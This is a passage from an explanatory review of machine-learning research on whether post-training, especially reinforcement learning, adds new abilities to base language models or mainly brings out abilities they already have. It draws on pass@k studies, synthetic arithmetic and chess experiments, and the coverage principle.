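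The word "wait" usually comes from training data, so its presence in a finished model is poor evidence that self-correction first arose during RL. But these models also gained about 43 points without the word, so finding it in a base model doesn't explain where most of the gain from RL comes from.

### The main reply: reasoning keeps improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the early evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples D:

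accuracy ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted for each model and task

If b were 5, every tenfold increase in examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

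They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the LIMA-trained model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24%. This seriously weakens the original evidence, because Zhou and colleagues had measured success by preference comparisons, which a model can win with good style while getting most of the answers wrong.

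The power law is harder to interpret. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills but points out that most of the gain comes from the first examples, and a power law with b above 1 flattens in this way. The later gains could come from a new ability or from more reliable use of an old one. Raghavendra and colleagues leave both possibilities open when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

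### Measuring an ability in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which Zhou and colleagues never defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of computer programs:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ of a model

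The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some compressed examples for fine-tuning, and others a small set of extra parameters. The models in their main tests had finished pre-training but not mid-training.

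A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Before this, none of the three models in the study had scored above 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo 3 to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the last points of accuracy can take much more data. Vergara-Browne's version of the hypothesis claims only that a good score takes little data.

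They then compared Olmo 3 7B at different stages. With random parameters, it never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they added. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but that took a program of about 600 kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. This suggests that post-training makes it easy to reach a good score that pre-training had already made possible.

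Post-training also raised the best score the models could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Part of that increase may have come from including GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data, but we would expect a much smaller rise if post-training only brought out abilities the model already had.

### How far the inference goes

Program length ignores running time, which matters for RL. The rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play fit in a few kilobytes, and DeepMind's AlphaZero used such a procedure to go from random moves to superhuman chess. By this measure, chess is a simple task even for a network with random parameters, which has no chess ability to bring out. Similarly, in RLVR, a short checking program and a list of problems can direct a very long training run. Adding a little information therefore shows that an ability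 was nearly present only if the added computation is also small.

When a short prompt or a thousand training examples is enough to produce an ability, it is sound to infer that the model already had most of it. Olmo 3 32B, for example, could almost do grade-school maths before any post-training. But this doesn't show that longer post-training works in the same way. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, on tests where the best models of that size now score above 90%. A prompt or a small amount of training may close most of the gap between base and post-trained models on such tests, but very little of it on problems that the base model almost never solves.

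Even if post-training mostly elicits existing abilities, it could still account for most of the progress from 2024 to 2026, because the base models of 2024 may already have had abilities that developers have since learned to bring out. Lambert similarly thinks that most of the gains users see come from post-training, and that pre-training determines how much there is to elicit. For pre-training and mid-training to explain the progress, newer base models must have more abilities to bring out than older ones did. Raghavendra and colleagues' results are consistent with that. When they fine-tuned different base models on the same examples, the models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead, however many examples they used.

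## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base model could not?

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually does not let a model solve problems on common maths and programming tests that its base model could not. A base model that gets a few hundred attempts at each problem solves about as many as its RL-trained version, and often more. The evidence is mixed on harder problems, where RL has taken at least one model from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly perfect scores.

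### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The first result comes mainly from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For maths, the paper compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that another team had trained by GRPO on two sets of maths problems. The models answered six sets of test problems, from grade-school maths to AIME 2024. They made up to 128 attempts at each problem on the easier tests and up to 1,024 on AIME.

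With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. The RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming and in maths problems with pictures. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and many later papers repeat or dispute their test.

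An invented test with two problems shows how a model's average can improve while it solves fewer problems.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@6 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 50.1% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

RL makes the model far better at A and far worse at B. The trained model solves more problems on average when each model gets up to five attempts per problem, but at six the base model moves ahead because it occasionally solves B. Training on A can hurt performance on B because the model uses the same parameters for both. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem during training, all eight fail 17% of the time on A and 66% of the time on B, so most of the reward comes from A. Training then makes an approach that works on A more common, even if it never works on B.

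Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones for testing.

| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. After that, the model improved mainly on the problems it was training on, and pass@256 fell by another 4.4 points. At 128 problems per step, it had gone through the training set about 29 times by the end. The drop in pass@256 may therefore come partly from repeating a small set of problems, and a larger, more varied set might reduce it. But repetition is a weaker explanation for why pass@256 on new problems never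 rose above the base model's in this run, even while pass@1 nearly tripled. Five other RL algorithms didn't change pass@256 much either.

The limit doesn't apply to all post-training. In the same study, a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning while current RL can't, though the teacher's own training had to produce them first.

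More recent experiments show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already had a 23.5% success rate on a single attempt, so these problems were not very hard for it.

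### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score 0.1% at pass@1 but 64% at pass@1,024. A base model that makes a thousand attempts can also reach some right answers through bad reasoning, although it doesn't guess uniformly.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, and had another model check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME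 2025. The 2025 contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the 2025 results.

The advantage was much smaller on two easier tests, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and it disappeared on Minerva. Wen and colleagues also tested only one RL-trained model. Their checker was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it may have marked some of the base model's shorter solutions as incomplete because they didn't look like R1's, though Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

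Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. They could judge six of the AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six, and the RL-trained model had one for four of six. Six problems are too few to rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues measured.

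Programming is a better test, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of test cases by luck. Yue and colleagues found the crossover there too. But Wen and colleagues cite another RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent programming problems. Guessing probably explains part of the crossover in competition maths, but not every crossover researchers have found.

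Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, so under GRPO a sound solution has an average advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36. Training then makes sound solutions more common. Their proof covers any case in which sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer. The proof assumes that the model already produces some sound solutions, so it explains why RL makes them more common but not how the first one could arise.

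### Problems that never produce a reward

The first success matters because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the model makes G attempts, then:

chance that every attempt fails = (1 − p)^G

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, all 16 attempts in a group fail 19% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 16 fail 98.4% of the time. At one in a million, the model would need about 62,500 groups to get one success on average.

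The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a result by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But real training sets usually contain problems of varying difficulty. Learning from an easier problem can also raise the model's chance of solving a harder one, until it sometimes solves the harder one and is rewarded for that too. RL therefore needs a base model that can solve some of the training problems, but it may eventually enable the model to solve others that the base model could not.

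Pre-training plays a large role because it can make correct answers common enough for RL to learn from. Improving a base model so that it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a million may not help someone who wants one good answer, but it gives RL enough correct answers to reinforce.

### Partial credit and easier problems first

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model could not solve at all at first, and found ways to get RL to start working on them. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept any tape that contains a given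 sequence of colours.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other puzzles from the same family:

1. With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, it learned nothing.
2. With a reward for the share of test cases passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct.
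3. From a model that had been through this warm-up, they switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

They call the sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt success after long training with little visible progress. The warm-up mattered because it made more successes available. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. A success rate of 0.01% therefore yields about one correct program every 13 steps, while a rate of 0.5%, still barely visible on a chart of scores, yields about four per step.

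Only some easier puzzles could replace the warm-up. After basic training, the model almost completely mastered HAS if it practised on puzzles about matching patterns of colours, but not if it practised on about equally hard puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

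These results are strong evidence that RL can teach a model a procedure it didn't have. The model learned general programming skills in pre-training, but it can't have learned solutions in a language that didn't exist yet. The result is narrow, though, because the model was trained for hundreds of steps on one family of puzzles and tested on the same family. The reward also gave partial credit based on how close each failed program came to being correct, and partial success is hard to measure for many problems outside programming.

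Sun and colleagues used a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, to test how far such learning spreads. After RL on separate skills, such as a moving container and gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems on several combinations it hadn't practised, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as finding starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly.

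Longer training may also get past the limit. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues ran RL for much longer than most earlier studies and on more kinds of task. Sun and colleagues cite its gains on puzzles with letters arranged in a grid, where the base model had done poorly, as the main evidence for the optimistic view. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the model could explore enough. The team also acknowledged some losses in pass@k, so longer training seems to widen a model's range on some tasks and narrow it on others. Extra training can help even after accuracy seems to plateau. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps after that point raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, on a measure that ignores formatting.

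### Combining skills the model already has

A new ability may be a new combination of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering them. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the functions' definitions and solved examples using them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions, with the definitions removed, until it could apply each function from its name alone. In the second stage, they trained it to apply one function to the result of another, rewarding it when the final string was correct. They tested it on chains of up to six functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage.

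RL on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. RL on only single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, was less effective than RL on the same two-function problems. It reached 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% for RL, and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems. The improvement therefore depended on the training method as well as on practice with the problems.

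Yuan and colleagues think the crossover on ordinary tests is partly a "reranking illusion" created by the tests themselves. On problems that a base model already solves within a few attempts, RL can do little except make it more reliable. If most of a test consists of such problems, the average score obscures RL's effect on the others. On hard combinations where the base model's pass@k was near zero, they found that RL raised it substantially.

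It is less clear that the model learned to combine functions from scratch. It could already solve some three-function problems before the second stage, and Llama's pre-training data must have included many nested function calls. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended chains of calculations only when the earlier fine-tuning data contained some short chains. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate maths skills rarely helped with problems that combine them. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL strengthened the model's existing preferences on easy puzzles, while on hard puzzles it brought out moves the model had almost never chosen.

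### What "could not" means

A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof or program that fits within its maximum length. Picking tokens at random would eventually do the same, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it would take about 10^518 attempts on average to produce one particular solution of 100 tokens.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. "Could not" then has to mean "did not within a stated number of attempts", and the answer can change with that number. In the invented example, suppose RL had reduced the chance of solving problem B to 0.1% instead of zero. The model would have about a 10% chance of solving B within 100 attempts, which looks like a lost ability, but it would almost always solve B within 10,000.

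Sampling settings also affect which solutions a model can produce. Yue and colleagues, like many researchers, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. This makes some solutions impossible to produce, even though the network assigns them a small probability.

Repeated failure on a single problem is also weak evidence that a model can't solve it. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Sun and colleagues' result is more convincing because it covers 12,800 failed attempts at closely related puzzles, which puts the average success rate below about 0.02%.

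Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which one. One success in a thousand attempts is of little use if a person has to read all thousand to find it.

### Tasks with many steps

Most of these experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent, a model that uses tools over several rounds, is limited by the number of rounds in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures success under both limits with pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds. For example, a question about the nationality of a film's director needs one search to find the director and a second to find the nationality, and more attempts don't replace the second search.

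Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions of this general kind, once with RL and once with SFT on expert solutions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt.

| Type of question | Before training | After SFT | After RL | Gained with RL | Lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
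| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the two models were about level with one attempt, and the RL-trained model's lead grew with k, the opposite of the usual crossover. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do when one search depends on another. Their results support a weaker claim, because RL gained five questions and lost one on each kind of search. The clear difference between the two kinds is in SFT, which helped with one and hurt with the other. The maths row, on a subject that neither model trained on, shows that a few questions can move in either direction by chance. RL's total of ten questions gained and two lost is probably more than chance, but it is a small effect on short tasks.

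Long agent tasks and research mathematics would be a harder test, because success may depend on dozens of steps. If a task has 40 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a trillion attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes it about once in eight attempts. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so their odds don't fall this fast, but improvements in per-step reliability still multiply over a long task.

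In this example, both sides of the dispute are right. RL taught the model no new step, since the base model could already do each one half the time. But RL made the whole task practical, because the base model would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to succeed once.

Progress in pre-training can be just as hard to see on such tasks. A newer base model that gets each step right 60% of the time, instead of 50%, is more than a thousand times as likely to finish, but it still succeeds only once in about 750 million attempts. Both base models would score zero on any practical test, and their difference would show only after post-training.

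## What do experiments that control every stage of training find?

The gain from reinforcement learning (RL) depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. This is the main finding of experiments in which researchers train small models from scratch and choose the data for every stage. RL adds most when earlier training has taught a model the parts of a task but the whole task is still slightly too hard for it. More pre-training also usually raises a model's score after RL.

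### Why researchers train models from scratch

Released base models differ in size, in the amount of pre-training data and in how many worked solutions that data contains, so when RL helps one model more than another, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Researchers who train the models themselves can vary one factor, such as the share of hard problems in pre-training, and keep everything else the same. Any gap between the final scores that exceeds the chance variation between runs is then an effect of that factor.

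Comparing copies saved during one long training run takes less compute than training a separate model for each amount of text, but *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that it can be misleading. The study compared two models that had each processed 40 billion tokens. One had completed its pre-training, with the learning rate falling fully, as it normally does. The other was a copy saved a quarter of the way through a longer run, before the learning rate had fallen fully. After the same SFT, the fully trained model solved 18.0% of the easiest MATH problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the saved copy solved 9.4%. Mao and colleagues' comparison of early and late copies of OLMo 2 may have the same flaw.

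### Arithmetic problems with a known difficulty

Zhang and colleagues generated all the training data for their 100-million-parameter models. Each problem starts as a network of quantities, where a program calculates each quantity from others by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A template then turns the network into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. For example, "three lions and twice as many elephants" and "three primary schools and twice as many high schools" need the same calculation. The researchers can therefore vary difficulty and context independently.

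The program also provides every correct step, so Zhang and colleagues could count a solution as correct only if all its steps and its final answer were right. This excludes the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on AIME.

They pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran RL on copies of this model, training each copy on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

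On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL extended what the model could solve if the training problems were of the right difficulty. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any the model had trained on. When RL instead used problems with 17 to 20 operations, the model succeeded too rarely to learn much.

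This reconciles many of the conflicting results on whether RL adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues found no gain from RL when models had many attempts at each problem, but they tested ordinary maths and programming, which pre-training data cover well. Sun and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues, found large gains on tasks they had invented. Zhang and colleagues got both results from the same base model by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

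### How pre-training data change the gain from RL

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL the same and varied the share of pre-training problems that were near the top of the 2-to-10 range. The larger that share, the better the model did both before and after RL. But RL added the most when the share was moderate. At 20%, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less at higher shares, so in a before-and-after comparison, RL's measured gain would be smaller for the better model, even though both models had the same RL.

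They also tested whether RL could carry a skill into a new context. In pre-training, the models learned to solve zoo problems with up to 20 operations, but all the school problems they were given had only two. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL did not teach the models to solve harder school problems. At 1%, RL taught them to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

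The 1% share amounted to about 100 million tokens here, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so 1% isn't a general threshold. The content of the data matters too. In a further test, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pre-training data but had up to 20 operations, and the models improved substantially on school problems even when RL used only zoo problems. A small amount of pre-training data can therefore determine whether RL works at all in a given area.

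### Mid-training and RL at equal cost

To compare mid-training with RL fairly, Zhang and colleagues gave both the same amount of compute. Next-token training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token. RL takes about 10: 2 to write the token, 2 to compare it with a reference copy of the model and 6 to train on it. An RL token therefore costs 10/6, or 5/3, as much:

equivalent mid-training tokens = 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

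RL on 102,400 problems, with six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt, takes as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens. Both stages mainly used problems with 11 to 14 operations.

Using 80% of the budget for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while the reverse split was best on problems with 15 to 20. On these hardest problems, combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. But RL alone had the best pass@128 on the same problems when the budget was 8.4 billion tokens or more, so part of mid-training's advantage disappeared when RL could run for longer.

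Mid-training also gave the model more information than RL did for the same compute. In mid-training, the model learned from complete solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. In RL, it had only the problems and a mark for each attempt. Complete solutions are easy to produce when a program generates the problems, but a developer who wants a model to solve problems that people can't solve has no solutions to give it.

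The quality of the RL also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by another 4–5%, with no change to the base model.

### Chess, from human games to puzzles

Chess offers a more realistic version of the same experiment, because people have recorded billions of moves and a program can check whether a move is the best one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) adds that general language models have historically played chess badly, which makes it easier to trace an improvement to the researchers' own training. In that study, SFT on sequences of best moves led to final scores similar to those from SFT on single best moves, but it made RL more stable and the model's stated reasoning more faithful.

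Shen and colleagues trained their chess models in three stages:

1. In pre-training, the model predicts the next move in games between people on the website Lichess. The full collection has 54 billion tokens.
2. In SFT, it imitates reasoning written entirely in chess moves: several ways the game might continue, followed by the best of them.
3. In RL, it solves puzzles that each have one correct line of play. It gets a reward of 1 if all its moves are correct and 0 otherwise.

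The pre-training data excluded every game that contained a puzzle position, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions in pre-training. The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and RL was run on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training.

### A formula for the score after RL

Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points to a model's score. Shen and colleagues combined this pattern with the effect of pre-training in one formula:

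R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | share of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt after RL |
| C | compute spent on RL |
| C_ref | a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ calculations |
| N | number of parameters |
| T | number of pre-training tokens |
| L | pre-training loss on games the model has not trained on |
| f(L) | score at the reference amount of RL compute |
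| g(N, T) | points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute |

Suppose, for example, that f(L) is 30% and g(N, T) is 4 points. The model would then score 30% with the reference amount of RL compute, 26% with a tenth of it and 22% with a hundredth.

Pre-training enters the formula twice. A lower loss raises f, the score at a given amount of RL. The ranking of models by loss closely matched their ranking by score after RL, with a correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted scores before RL less well, so comparing two base models directly on puzzles might miss part of the advantage that the one with the lower loss would have after RL.

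More pre-training tokens also raise g, so the model gains more from the same increase in RL. Shen and colleagues refitted the formula several times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The formula predicts well close to the data. When it was fitted without one run and used to predict that run's scores from its model size and number of tokens, the typical error was 1.9 points. When it was fitted without any of the 680-million-parameter models, the largest in the data, the error for those models was 4.8 points. The straight line must eventually bend, because no score can exceed 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained for long enough to show where this happens. Their estimated maximum scores ranged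 from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

### Dividing compute between pre-training and RL

In the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share for pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. A small budget left the model too weak for RL to help much, but with a larger one, further pre-training brought smaller improvements and RL became the better use of compute. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to choose the model size as well, the best RL share rose from about 20% for 50 million parameters to 28% for 680 million. Moderate departures from the best share reduced performance only slightly.

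RL raised pass@16 for the smallest model, mostly early in training. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, which is why these models often gained more from extra pre-training.

### What RL does to individual moves

A chess position has few enough legal moves that Shen and colleagues could estimate the model's probability of playing each one. For each position, they sampled 128 pieces of reasoning and averaged the move probabilities that followed. They then compared the model before and after RL.

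On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the correct move more likely when it was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, two other changes became more common. RL sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes left it outside the top three while making the most likely wrong move even more likely. Both could happen in the same position. On one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. After 750 steps of RL, the correct move was the most likely, but another wrong move still had a large share of the probability.

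These opposite changes help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly moved. The model began solving some puzzles it had almost never solved before, but it repeated its mistakes more consistently on others.

These experiments are also relevant to Karan and Du's finding that sampling a base model differently can reproduce much of the gain from RL. Their power sampling raises the probability of every solution to the same power, so it can make the likeliest solutions more likely but can't change the order in which solutions rank. If RL did only this, a single exponent would turn the move probabilities before RL into those after it. In one 50-million-parameter model, the best single exponent explained 68% of the variation after 50 steps but only 56% after 750. On average, RL shifted probability toward moves that were already likely, but it also changed how moves ranked, and did so more as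 training went on.

In their reasoning, the models learned to consider more and better candidate moves, but didn't learn to look much further ahead.

### The same pattern in mathematics

To see whether their results held for ordinary text, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 copies at different points in pre-training and fully lowered the learning rate for each, which avoids the problem with saved copies described above. All the copies then went through the same SFT and the same RL on maths problems.

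Again, copies with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pre-training improved faster during RL. This is a useful check on the direction of the effects, but it can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count. All the copies had the same size and data mix, so their loss fell as their token count rose. The chess experiments could partly separate the two.

### When more training stops helping

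Qi and colleagues looked for the point at which more training at each stage stops helping. They trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, using ordinary text throughout. They started with educational web pages, moved on to mathematical web pages, and finished with SFT and RL on maths problems.

For the 1-billion-parameter model, general pre-training reached that point fairly early. After all the later training stages, the model solved 18.0% of maths test problems if it had started with 80 billion tokens of general text, 17.5% with 160 billion and 20.1% with 320 billion. On some tests outside maths, scores fell when pre-training went beyond 160 billion tokens.

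A larger model gained more from the extra text. With 4 billion parameters, the score after RL rose from 15.7% to 27.8% when general pre-training increased from 80 to 160 billion tokens, so the early plateau is partly due to small model size. Shen and colleagues also suggest that the score after RL rises more slowly because pre-training loss falls more slowly as training continues, which fits their formula.

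Mid-training on mathematical web pages made a large difference. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of grade-school problems without this stage and 21.0% with 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text. With mathematical text alone, it solved slightly fewer, 19.3%, probably because it forgot some of its general training. Without the mid-training stage, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone, and the gain from RL grew as Qi and colleagues added more mathematical text.

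Too much SFT left less for RL to improve. Qi and colleagues divided 100,000 examples between SFT and RL in different proportions. Maths scores were highest when more of the examples went to SFT, while scores on other kinds of reasoning were highest when more went to RL.

During RL, single-attempt accuracy kept rising until the model had gone through the problems 8 to 16 times, but pass@16 fell after the fourth time. This matches the results of Yue and colleagues, although in this experiment the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned before RL.

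### Why predicting text prepares a model for RL

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a mathematical explanation of how pre-training makes post-training possible. Pre-training loss is an average, but a model that makes many attempts at a problem needs a good answer to be likely enough to appear among them. Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile:

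Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) ÷ π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt and y is a response drawn at random from the source of the training data. π(y | x) is the probability that the source produces y given x, π̂(y | x) is the probability that the model does, and N is the number of attempts. Cov_N is therefore the share of responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is, so a lower value is better despite the name.

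For example, suppose the source gives a certain proof 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.5% of the time. The model is 20 times less likely than the source to give the proof, so the proof counts against the model when N is 10 but not when N is 100.

Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best, works if and only if Cov_N is low. The result assumes that the training data include good answers often enough, since imitating a source that never solves a problem wouldn't help.

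A model with a lower loss can still have worse coverage, as in this invented example:

| | How much too unlikely the model makes the responses | Extra loss per response | Cov_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 times, for all of them | 1.10 | 0% |
| Model B | not at all for 90% of them, 1,000 times for the other 10% | 0.69 | 10% |

Model B predicts better on average, but in ten attempts it will almost never produce the responses to which it gives very little probability. Reinforcing those responses with RL would be difficult for the same reason. In an experiment on paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than loss did when N was large.

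Loss does put a limit on how bad coverage can be. If D is the extra loss for a whole response, then:

Cov_N ≤ D ÷ (ln N − 1)

For model B and N = 1,000, the limit is 11.7% and the true value is 10%. But D adds up over all the tokens in a response, so for long responses the limit soon exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The main theorem shows that next-token prediction can still give good coverage even then. Coverage improves faster than loss as the amount of data grows, and it needn't get worse as responses get longer.

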